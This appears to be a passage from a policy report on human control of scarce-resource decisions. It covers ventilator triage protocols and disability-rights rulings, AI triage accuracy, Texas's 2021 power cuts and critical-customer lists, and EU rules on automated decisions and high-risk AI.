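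Maria could lose her place under Pittsburgh's policy too. Officers regularly reassess patients, using clinical judgment as well as a new score. The policy leaves the timing open so that reassessments can follow the usual course of the disease. This seems wiser than New York's fixed timetable, although it gives a family less warning of when the decision will come.

### The officer and the appeal

Both protocols keep the triage officer apart from the treating doctor, whose duty is to one patient. The separation should make decisions more objective and spare doctors from taking a ventilator from someone in their own care. It also splits two parts of meaningful human control, knowledge of the patient and the authority to decide. The treating doctor, who knows the patient best, can't make the decision, and New York's officer makes it with only second-hand information.

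Pittsburgh's policy gives triage officers 90 minutes, if possible, to make the first assessment, during which the patient can have temporary breathing support. It limits officers' shifts to 13 hours and recommends practice drills. Officers have a lot of authority over individual cases, but they can't change the criteria or apply any principle that the policy doesn't contain.

If Frank's family appeals the first decision in Pittsburgh, they can argue only that the team miscalculated his score or misapplied a tie-breaker, and the team must then recalculate. Appeals against taking away a ventilator go to a separate committee of at least three people, which decides by majority and must do so quickly enough not to harm the patients waiting for the machine. No appeal can succeed by arguing that the life-expectancy points are unfair.

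New York also allows appeals over procedural mistakes and adds a later review of every case. The review can't help a patient who has died, but reviewers who see all the cases together could notice that one officer keeps scoring patients differently from the others.

### Lives or years of life

The Pittsburgh document argues that counting survivors is too narrow a measure of doing good. It notes that American rules for allocating donated lungs also consider how long recipients are expected to live afterwards. Most people would probably agree that this matters in an extreme case, where one patient has a few weeks to live and the other has decades.

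New York's task force considered only short-term survival because longer forecasts leave more room for personal bias and for opinions about a patient's quality of life. Some disabilities shorten life, as do illnesses that are more common among poor people, so even with perfect forecasts the extra points would count those disadvantages against people a second time. Pittsburgh tried to reduce these problems by penalising only a very short life expectancy and by refusing to publish a list of qualifying diseases, which doctors might have applied automatically. Its rule is much milder than maximising years of life, but Frank still loses his place because of it.

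Some countries and hospitals used age more directly. Doctors in northern Italy considered it in March 2020, and the Belgian Society of Intensive Care recommended that elderly people living in retirement homes should not normally go to intensive care, according to *Tragic choices in intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Newdick, Sheehan and Dunn, 2020). Age helps to predict survival, but doctors can learn very little about a particular resident's lungs from the fact that they live in a retirement home.

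A score can be biased even if it leaves out age and life expectancy. In 2021, researchers using American intensive-care records found that Black patients died less often than white patients with the same SOFA score. The score therefore overestimated Black patients' risk of death, which could give some of them lower priority for care.

The kidney component is probably part of the explanation. It depends on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so a patient can arrive with several points for damage that has been stable for years and has little to do with the emergency. New Mexico revised its protocol after reviewing the research on crisis standards and equity.

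### Disability-rights challenges in the United States and England

In March 2020 disabled people and their organisations began filing complaints with the civil-rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services about state triage plans. On 28 March the office issued a bulletin warning hospitals not to deny care because of disability or old age. Eleven days later it closed its case against Alabama, which had withdrawn an older plan that described people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for a ventilator.

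Later agreements, including ones with Tennessee and Utah, dealt with less obvious problems. SOFA's brain component depends partly on how well a patient speaks and moves, so a person with cerebral palsy could get a worse score without being more likely to die. The two states agreed that staff should adjust such tools when a disability would distort the result. They also agreed to protect ventilators that patients bring from home.

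New York's guidelines didn't offer that protection. People who lived on a ventilator at home or in a care facility could keep it there, but if they entered a hospital they would face triage like everyone else. The task force knew this might frighten them away from hospitals, and accepted that risk in order to treat all hospital patients equally. The treatment is equal in a narrow sense, because ventilator users risk losing their means of breathing by going to hospital, and someone with a broken leg doesn't.

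In May 2024 the department turned much of this into a general rule under the Rehabilitation Act, which covers hospitals that take federal money. The rule barred these hospitals from denying or limiting treatment because of stereotypes about disability or a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. Doctors could still consider whether treatment would work for a particular patient.

On 20 March 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for the NHS in England, told doctors to assess adults on the Clinical Frailty Scale when considering intensive care. The scale runs from 1, for very fit, to 9, for terminally ill, and depends heavily on how much help someone needs with daily life. Needing more help can be a useful sign in an 85-year-old who has been getting weaker, but a healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability may need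 the same help and have an excellent chance of survival. After disability groups objected, NICE amended the guidance on 25 March, telling doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism.

### Germany's two triage rulings

When the pandemic began, Germany's hospitals had no binding law on triage, only recommendations from DIVI, the country's association for intensive care and emergency medicine. Several severely disabled people argued in court that the recommendations didn't protect them. The Federal Constitutional Court decided in their favour, and its *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021) summarises the decision. DIVI had said that disability must not count, but it treated frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor outlook, and doctors might confuse either with disability.

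The judges held that parliament had a duty to act, because disabled people's lives were at risk and they couldn't protect themselves. The law had to ensure that doctors considered only a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness. Parliament could choose how to do this, for instance by setting criteria, training staff or requiring several people to decide together.

It responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree, and hospitals had to document the process. The section also prohibited "ex-post triage", which means taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. Once Frank was on the ventilator, he would have kept it even if someone with a better chance had arrived later.

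Fourteen doctors, supported by a doctors' union, challenged the section, and the court struck it down in an order published on 4 November 2025. The judges reasoned that choosing how to treat patients is part of a doctor's occupational freedom, which only a legislature with power over the subject may restrict. In this case that power belonged to Germany's 16 states, because the section dealt with the consequences of a pandemic and didn't help to fight the disease. Two of the eight judges dissented.

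All of section 5c is void, including the two-doctor requirement and the ban on ex-post triage, according to the official notice in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). The judges did not decide whether those rules were acceptable in themselves. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that the 2021 ruling still stands, so legislators must protect disabled patients, but Germany currently has no triage statute that does so.

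The states have been slow to fill the gap. In a written question in Berlin's parliament, *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt*, Wahlen (2025) asked which rules would apply in the meantime. The city's government named none. It replied that Berlin had no triage situation at present and that it wanted identical rules in all 16 states. In June 2026, four and a half years after the first ruling, the states' health ministers agreed that a statute was necessary (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). They ordered a legal opinion on whether the states could pass one themselves or needed a federal law.

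The *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026) sets out what disability organisations want. Hospitals would record the facts behind each decision and appoint a trained advocate for disabled patients. The ban on ex-post triage would return, and doctors could not choose between patients with a real chance of survival by comparing how good their chances were.

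The documentation and the advocate seem well worth having. Under the other two demands, doctors could neither compare patients' chances nor move a ventilator, so they would usually leave it with whoever arrived first. New York's task force rejected arrival time as a tie-breaker because it disadvantages people who struggle to reach a hospital. But a patient in a German intensive-care bed would not have to fear that a stranger's better prognosis could end the treatment. Probably no statute could avoid both problems while ventilators are short.

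### AI in emergency departments and ambulance control rooms

Calculating a SOFA score takes only blood tests, a bedside examination and simple addition. Developers are now building machine-learning models for the more common kind of triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently an arriving patient needs a doctor. The EU's AI Act classes such systems as high-risk.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage but could combine only four to estimate how well AI identifies adults who will deteriorate or need critical care. The pooled AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.874. AUC is similar to the Harrell's C used for England's shielding model, and this value means the AI ranks a patient who became critically ill above one who didn't about 87% of the time.

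Four studies compared AI directly with an alternative, and the AI's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher. But results varied widely between hospitals, and Ashour and El-Banna estimate that the AUC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. Few developers had tested their models properly on outside data or shown that the predicted risks matched how often the outcomes occurred.

Even with a reliable AUC, somebody has to choose a threshold, the predicted risk above which staff treat a patient as urgent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 emergency department visitors are critically ill. The figures below are invented, but both columns could come from a single model with an AUC of about 0.87.

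| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients found | 118 | 172 |
| Critically ill patients missed | 82 | 28 |
| False alarms | 784 | 2,940 |

Lowering the threshold finds 54 more critically ill patients but causes 2,156 more false alarms, about 40 for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how staff respond to an alarm. Forty false alarms are a small burden if a nurse only takes another blood pressure reading, but if each one takes up a resuscitation bay for an hour, they could delay care for people who are just as ill. A quiet department could sensibly choose a lower threshold than a crowded one.

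Ashour and El-Banna modelled this trade-off too. Under their assumptions, staff using AI would miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients per 10,000 visits but get 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the two low figures go together and the two high figures do too, that is three or four false alarms for each extra patient found, which most hospitals would accept. These figures are projections for chosen thresholds and rates of illness, and no hospital has observed them.

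Ambulance dispatchers face the same choice with less information, since they can't see the patient. Researchers in Copenhagen ran a randomised trial, published in 2021, of software that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. About one in eight of the calls it flagged turned out to be a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 93% of these arrests, while those who didn't recognised just over 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. The software had little room to help because dispatchers already recognised most of these arrests without it. How people respond to such a tool can matter as much as its accuracy, and researchers have studied those responses separately with nurses.

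RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* reports that parts of the NHS already use AI when patients first get in touch, usually through a general practice, but that little is known about how well it works. The paper describes an evaluation of the technology.

### A fixed rule or the doctor's judgment

Without a rule, Frank's and Maria's chances depend on which doctor is on duty. According to Newdick and colleagues, one conscientious doctor might put existing patients first, another might try to save the most people, and a third might go by the queue or favour health workers. Experts also told the German court that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives and that unconscious stereotypes can affect treatment. A fixed rule limits both the variation between doctors and the effect of these biases.

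A rule also gives people outside the hospital a say, since they can't debate a decision that a doctor makes on the spot. Arosemena, in *Some cautious reflections on triage and human rights*, argues that the public should be able to debate triage rules beforehand because triage involves value judgments as well as medicine. Arosemena also warns against overregulation, because doctors need the authority to act quickly.

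Newdick and colleagues oppose using a formula to make the final decision. They distinguish consistent outcomes, where similar patients always get the same answer, from a consistent procedure, where decision-makers always weigh the same considerations but may reach different answers. They think hospitals can't achieve consistent outcomes, because people reasonably disagree about values and each hospital's circumstances differ, and that a formula would only hide this difficulty. They would instead have a team of senior doctors decide hard cases within a common framework.

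English courts have accepted decisions of roughly this kind. In April 2020 the High Court let a London hospital end a mental health patient's stay to make room for people with COVID-19. It held that a hospital may prefer the patient with greater need or greater expected benefit, as long as it decides rationally and under a lawful policy.

New York's timetable supports the case for leaving decisions to doctors' judgment. Doctors who knew the new disease would have seen by the fifth day that the timetable was wrong, while a strict rule would have repeated the mistake in every hospital. Pennsylvania's business waivers support the case against it. Reviewers there followed a common procedure but still gave different answers to identical requests, and applicants couldn't tell whether the differences came from judgment or inconsistency. A family whose relative has just lost a ventilator wouldn't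 be able to tell either.

There is a good case for deciding in advance which factors may count while leaving doctors some room in how they apply them. The agreements in Tennessee and Utah are a useful model, since staff there follow the score but correct it when a disability distorts it. The same exception could cover a patient whose kidneys have been weak but stable for years. Triage officers would need to record each correction and the reason for it, so that reviewers could check whether similar patients had received the same correction.

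## Automatic power cuts and lists of critical customers

Pittsburgh's triage officers have up to 90 minutes to make a first assessment. When a grid suddenly runs short of power, equipment may have to cut off many thousands of customers within a second, so nobody can consider them one by one. People still control who loses power, but they do so months or years earlier, by deciding which parts of the network the equipment may switch off.

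### Half a second to disconnect

Mains electricity in the United States alternates 60 times a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). The generators in power stations spin in step to produce it. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines. They slow down and the frequency falls, so a falling frequency signals a shortage everywhere on the grid at once. At first, it falls at this rate:

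fall in Hz per second = 60 × shortfall ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

Suppose Texas suddenly loses 2,300 megawatts (MW) of generation, roughly the loss its grid operator keeps reserves to cover, while its spinning machines store 300,000 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy. If nothing slowed the fall, the frequency would drop by 0.23 Hz per second and reach 59.3 Hz in about three seconds. Other generators normally slow the fall by raising their output, but they can't if they are already running at full power.

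The first relays act when the grid's frequency falls to 59.3 Hz. These devices measure the frequency and open switches, typically within half a second, to disconnect preset blocks of customers. The Texas settings below come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the grid.

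| Frequency | Automatic response in Texas |
|---|---|
| 59.7 Hz | Customers who have agreed to serve as reserves disconnect |
| 59.4 Hz or lower for nine minutes | Power stations may start to disconnect |
| 59.3 Hz | Relays cut at least 5% of demand |
| 58.9 Hz | Relays cut at least 15% in total |
| 58.5 Hz | Relays cut at least 25% in total |

When the frequency falls slowly, operators usually order the cuts themselves. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, decides how many megawatts to cut and divides the total among local power companies in fixed shares. Each company chooses which circuits to switch off, and is supposed to rotate them so that no neighbourhood goes without power for long.

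Overriding the decision for a single customer is one of the five points of control, but it is hardly possible here because both methods disconnect whole circuits. Defining the categories of critical customers matters much more, because power companies try to spare circuits that serve hospitals, police stations, waterworks and other "critical loads".

### Four minutes and 37 seconds left

In February 2021 extreme cold froze equipment at power stations across Texas and reduced their supply of gas. ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 MW from neighbouring grids. At 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, its operators ordered a first cut of 1,000 MW, and the frequency recovered within minutes. Then more generators failed, and the operators ordered further cuts of 1,000 MW at 1:45 and 3,000 MW at 1:50.

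At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started the nine-minute timers at power stations producing about 17,000 MW. Losing those stations could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. The frequency reached its lowest point, 59.304 Hz, at 1:54. The operators ordered a further 3,500 MW of cuts a minute later, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz with four minutes and 37 seconds left on the timers.

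The relays that disconnect customers had little part in this. The frequency stopped falling just above their first setting, and they disconnected only about 276 MW. The relays alone might not have saved the grid. If the frequency had stayed at 59.35 Hz, it would have shut down power stations after nine minutes without triggering the relays. Those stations were also supplying about 28% of the power on the grid, more than the 25% of demand that the relays had to be able to cut.

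FERC and NERC concluded that the operators were right to order the cuts. The operators had the authority, the live data and just enough time to decide how much power to cut, but who lost power depended on the power companies' lists of circuits.

The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the power cuts, including hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and illnesses made worse by the cold.

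### Why some neighbourhoods stayed dark

The power companies had planned for much smaller and shorter cuts. They had to protect critical circuits and keep others in reserve for the relays, which left too few to rotate. A simplified calculation shows the effect:

share of time without power = demand to be cut ÷ demand available for rotation

On 15 and 16 February, ERCOT ordered cuts of 14% to 28% of demand. Suppose a company has to cut 28%, has reserved 25% for relays and has another 30% (an invented figure) on critical circuits. That leaves 45% for rotation, so each of those circuits is off 62% of the time. If the critical share grows to 47%, only 28% is left, and those customers have no power until the emergency eases.

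Some companies reached that point. The head of Austin Energy, the city's power company, said that every circuit still running served something critical, so it had nothing left to switch off in exchange. Adding a customer to the critical list therefore leaves everyone else worse off, much as adding people to a priority group for vaccination does.

FERC and NERC recommended looking at remote-controlled switches that divide large circuits into smaller parts, and at using smart meters to find large users that could safely go without power, such as an idle factory. This would give companies more load they could include in rotating outages without removing a hospital's protection.

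### Gas sites missing from the list

Many Texas power stations burn gas, and many gas wells and processing plants need electricity. Cutting power to these gas facilities can reduce the fuel supply, which causes more generators to fail and forces operators to cut off more customers.

Most of the gas production and processing sites in the inquiry's sample were not protected as critical customers. Owners had to apply for protection, and the application form then in use excluded "field services", a term that usually includes gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled sites in a scheme that allowed ERCOT to cut their power in an emergency. ERCOT didn't choose which circuits to cut, and it hadn't anticipated that its orders would cut off part of the grid's fuel supply.

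Power cuts to gas facilities explain only part of the disaster. Loss of power caused 23.5% of the fall in gas production between 8 and 20 February, but that figure includes outages from power lines brought down by the weather, which nobody could separate from the ordered cuts. Frozen equipment and other effects of the weather caused 58%. Most of the gas-fired generators that had fuel problems had them before ERCOT ordered its first cut. Still, the cuts to gas facilities would have been fairly cheap to prevent, since that mainly required a correct list of critical customers.

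Texas then made critical status the default for most gas facilities. Under the *Critical Designation of Natural Gas Infrastructure* from the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, facilities now classed as critical in an energy emergency include pipelines, processing plants, storage sites and any gas well producing more than 250,000 cubic feet a day. Operators must confirm this status twice a year and, if a site needs electricity from the grid, certify that they have sent its details to the power company. They can apply for an exception if, for instance, all of a facility's gas leaves the state.

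In the first round, 438 companies registered at least 38,471 assets, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Texas Natural Gas Companies Submit Critical Designations* (2022). Companies that failed to file faced penalties of up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

A power company can't use a list that long to decide what to keep running when it can't protect everything. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Guidance Document for Power Delivery and Restoration During Energy Emergencies* therefore suggests three tiers. The first includes the largest wells and the pipelines that feed power stations directly, and the third includes the smallest wells. Power companies may depart from these tiers, and even first-tier sites aren't guaranteed power. CISA's broad list of essential workers had similarly left state officials to decide whom to put first.

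National rules also changed in February 2024, when FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* made protecting gas sites that supply power stations part of emergency planning. Camacho explains in *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance* that companies ordering cuts must consider the effects on these sites, and that grid operators may not count on interrupting them to save power. Companies must also identify every year which local firms have to help carry out the cuts, and notify them.

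### Households that depend on medical equipment

Texas has a separate register for people who need electricity for their health. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Critical Load Industrial Customers, Critical Load Public Safety Customers* (2018), a household can qualify in two ways. "Critical care" status is for someone who needs an electrical device to stay alive, and it lasts two years. "Chronic condition" status is for someone whose serious illness would get much worse without a device, heating or cooling. It lasts 90 days, or up to a year if the condition is lifelong.

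A doctor sends the form to the power company, which may check that the doctor is real but may not dispute the diagnosis. The rules include sensible protections against delay. The household gets temporary status if the form is incomplete or the company hasn't processed it within two working days, and the family has 14 days to supply anything missing before they have to start again.

The rules for renewal are stricter. The company must send most registered households a reminder at least 45 days before their status expires, but those with 90-day status don't get one. A household that doesn't return the renewal form in time loses its place on the register, even if the patient still needs the device.

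Registration entitles a household to notice of interruptions and some protection against disconnection over unpaid bills, but it doesn't guarantee power. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *PUC Critical Care Form* (2024) tells people who can't do without electricity to arrange their own back-up supply or another alternative. That may mean buying a battery or a generator, which some families can't afford. Notice is also of limited use when an operator orders a cut in the middle of the night.

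The Texas Administrative Code's definition of critical loads covers both hospitals and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home. A hospital may have a circuit largely to itself, but a patient at home shares one with the neighbours. If each circuit serves 1,000 homes and one home in 1,000, scattered at random, is registered as critical, the chance that a circuit has at least one registered home is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A company that spared all of these circuits would have only about 37% of its circuits left for both rotating outages and automatic cuts by relays.

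The register could still save lives if someone used it to deliver batteries or move patients to a place with power. Smart meters might eventually let companies keep individual homes connected, but only while the circuit has power.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, relays disconnected customers in Spain and Portugal as designed, but both countries still lost all their power. The initial problem was high voltage, not too little supply. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, explains the sequence.

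Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high. Some generators in Spain had been helping to hold the voltage down, so when they disconnected, it rose further and others disconnected too. The first of three large losses of generation came at 12:32:57. By 12:33:19, so much had been lost that the frequency was falling. Two seconds later, the peninsula had lost its ordinary power lines to France and Morocco.

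The relays couldn't stop this because they responded to frequency, not voltage. Cutting off customers may have made the voltage problem worse, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at a higher voltage. In terms of the tracking condition, the relays tracked the shortage of power but not the danger causing it.

Spain had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to connect them manually. They had disconnected some earlier that day because the voltage had been too low. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. ENTSO-E's panel found several other causes, including generators that didn't follow the rules on voltage control and faced no financial penalty for it. The panel recommended updating the automatic defences to deal with rapid voltage changes.

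Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The panel called the blackout the first of its kind in Europe, which partly explains why the defences weren't ready for it.

### Data centres before homes

Texas has also tried to change who loses power first. Senate Bill 6 requires data centres and other very large users to accept cuts during an emergency. It took effect on 20 June 2025, according to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas policy summary. The law firm Butler Snow notes that the requirement applies to non-critical customers who connect to the high-voltage network after 31 December 2025. Pillsbury, another law firm, explains that power companies must have procedures for these cuts and install any equipment needed for them.

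Utility Dive reports that the law also creates a voluntary scheme for users of 75 MW or more, who could reduce demand or switch to back-up generators when asked. Fourteen users of that size could have covered ERCOT's first order to cut power in 2021, and about 267 could have covered the peak cut of 20,000 MW. Large users could therefore spare homes from cuts in a small emergency and at least make it easier to rotate outages in a severe one.

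Cutting power to most data centres endangers life less than cutting it to a cold house where someone uses a ventilator, so the priority seems right. But somebody has to decide which large users are critical. A data centre that runs an ambulance service's control system has a better claim to power than one that mines cryptocurrency, and a power company may not be able to tell them apart.

Operators may also have too little time to give notice before cutting power. According to the law firm White & Case, Texas regulators ruling on a data centre beside a generator required ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". In 2021 only 31 minutes passed between ERCOT's first order and the start of the nine-minute timers. If operators had had to wait an hour, the cuts could have come too late, so the exception to the notice rule is essential.

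### What control in advance requires

Controlling automatic power cuts in advance requires an accurate register of critical customers that reaches the people who choose which circuits to cut. A gas plant on a state list but not on its power company's list can still lose power. Sites and patients also change, which is a good reason to renew registrations regularly, but missing a form shouldn't be enough to remove a patient who still depends on a machine.

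The plans need testing under conditions worse than the last emergency. ERCOT didn't hold its winter 2020 drills for ordering cuts because of the pandemic. It checked every year whether companies had enough customers on relays, but before the summer peak. During the February cuts, one company found that more than 60% of its demand was on relay circuits, which prevented it from rotating cuts through much of the rest. A realistic winter drill might have revealed this. Tests should also cover cases where disconnecting customers is the wrong response, as it was in Spain.

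Someone must also be responsible for omissions from the list. Before 2021, ERCOT let power companies choose which circuits to cut. The companies relied on gas producers to register as critical customers, but the form seemed to exclude those producers. Texas now clearly requires gas operators to file and penalizes those that fail to.

No one has a similar duty to find unregistered patients. Electricity retailers must tell customers about the medical register twice a year, but if a patient never applies or a doctor never sends the form, the household stays unregistered without anyone breaking a rule. Health agencies or suppliers of home ventilators could search their own records for these patients, as NHS Digital did for England's shielding list, and ask them whether they want to register.

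## What the law says about a human decision

Most decisions about organs, benefits, police protection and emergency care leave time for a person to be involved, unlike a relay that cuts off a street's power in half a second. Lawmakers in the EU, the UK, the United States and Canada have written rules on when a person must take part in these decisions. Some of these rules give the person affected a right. Others only put duties on the organisation that uses the system, and the person affected may be unable to enforce those duties.

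### The EU's right against fully automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a benefit would qualify. The article covers any automated technique, from a one-line rule to a neural network. But it protects only people, so a company that a program had wrongly classed as non-essential couldn't use it.

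Organisations may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result. A law that authorises the decision must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Nearly every medical score uses health data, and decisions that use such data also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

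Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a person who merely passes on the computer's answer doesn't count as human involvement. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time for a review. Pennsylvania's waiver reviewers, who had a little over ten minutes per request, might have formally met this standard.

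National data protection authorities can ban unlawful processing and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. People can also go to court and claim compensation.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case in which one company had calculated a score and another had acted on it (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision.

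The judges held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it. The judges also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, so it applies even if nobody has invoked it.

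The case was about credit, but the same reasoning could apply to other scores. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are on a liver waiting list in an EU country. A surgeon considers whether Ruth should have the liver, so a person takes part in the decision about her. Unless Ruth's surgeon refuses it, the program passes over Daniel without anyone considering him, and his own surgeon may never learn that a suitable liver existed. Daniel therefore has a better argument under Article 22 than Ruth.

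The transplant body could reasonably reply that ranking Daniel second decides nothing, because he keeps his chance of the next liver. It could also point to a law that authorises the ranking, such as Germany's Transplantation Act, which requires allocation by rules that reflect medical knowledge, particularly on urgency and the chance of success. A court would then probably have to decide whether Daniel had adequate safeguards, and would be less likely to ban the ranking.

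The judges did not specify how often an organisation must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A bank that nearly always refuses applicants with low scores clearly does, but a welfare office that departs from its score one time in four would be harder to judge.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would have let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would weaken what is now a ban with limited exceptions.

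EU governments seem to have dropped the proposed change to Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that it had disappeared from a draft compromise. The Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, settled its position on 21 October 2026, as its *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists changes on research, pseudonymised data and breach reports, but none to Article 22.

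Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form, though negotiators could reopen it.

### Which uses count as high-risk

An organisation can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a person a real part in the decision, but this doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act, because that category depends on what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties the Act imposes for high-risk systems.

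Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the list with examples. The Commission released the draft for consultation in May 2026 and had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

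| Area | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits and health care | Ranking people for a limited number of home-care hours | Choosing which official should assess an application |
| Emergency calls and triage | Alerting staff that a waiting call may be life-threatening | Transcribing a call without rating its urgency |
| Electricity supply | Detecting faults to support decisions on shutdowns or sharing out load | Forecasting demand |
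| Crime victims | Estimating a woman's risk of domestic violence | Estimating which places are dangerous |

The left-hand examples include systems that only advise. Dispatchers still made the decision when they used Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest software, but a similar tool would be high-risk. A program that flags benefit claims for a human to investigate would also be high-risk, because the flag alone can delay a payment.

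In the draft, a system that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the list, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude anyone. England used its shielding model, QCovid, to give people earlier vaccination. If an EU health service used a similar model that way, the system would probably be high-risk.

Emergency triage software that performs a clinical assessment may be a medical device. If it also needs an outside body's approval, the Act's product rules apply to it. Other tools that prioritise patients in an emergency department come under Annex III.

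The electricity entry covers only safety components that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and only if the operator is on its country's list of critical entities. An AI system that prevents a grid from collapsing could qualify. One that chooses which neighbourhoods lose power might not, even if its choice cut off someone's ventilator, because the grid would be equally safe either way. The draft is also hard to apply here because it gives fault detection that supports operators' decisions as an example of high-risk use, but excludes fault detection that operators check.

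No entry covers decisions about which businesses may stay open in an emergency. The benefits entry concerns individuals, and permission to trade isn't the kind of public benefit it describes.

### An exemption that scores can't use

A provider is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. Providers judge for themselves whether a system meets one of these conditions, but the European Commission wants them to interpret the conditions narrowly.

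A chatbot that tells a caseworker how old an applicant is could be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's case could not, because its answer would influence the decision. Providers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, since the draft treats the parts as one system if their joint output shapes the decision.

The exemption never applies to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health or behaviour. Practically no score in this field therefore qualifies for it. VioGén-style assessments are profiling, and the draft calls domestic-violence tools a "classic example" of predicting who will become a victim.

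The condition on past decisions could be useful, though. The draft would exempt a system that looks for inconsistencies in officials' completed eligibility checks, as long as it doesn't propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate the staff. With such a tool, Pennsylvania's managers might have noticed much earlier that massage therapists were getting different answers.

### Is a regression-based organ score covered?

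These rules apply only to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It does not cover a system that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Stanford's vaccine formula.

The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, whose weights came from a regression, is a harder case. The AI Act doesn't bind British bodies, but a transplant organisation in the EU could use the same method.

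Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) seems at first to exclude such a score. It places systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition. Under the guidelines, long use is a further sign that a system does only basic data processing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded logistic regression, which is closely related to the Cox regression behind the liver score.

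ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement from an Irish civil-liberties group, disputes that reading. It argues that paragraph 42 applies to methods that make calculations faster, for example by approximating part of a weather simulation, and not to regressions that help decide who gets a benefit. ICCL also points out that, under the Act's explanatory text, any one of learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to go beyond basic data processing.

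Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, sorts systems by how much the data shape them:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A rule written in full |
| 1 | The weights in a fixed equation | Ordinary regression |
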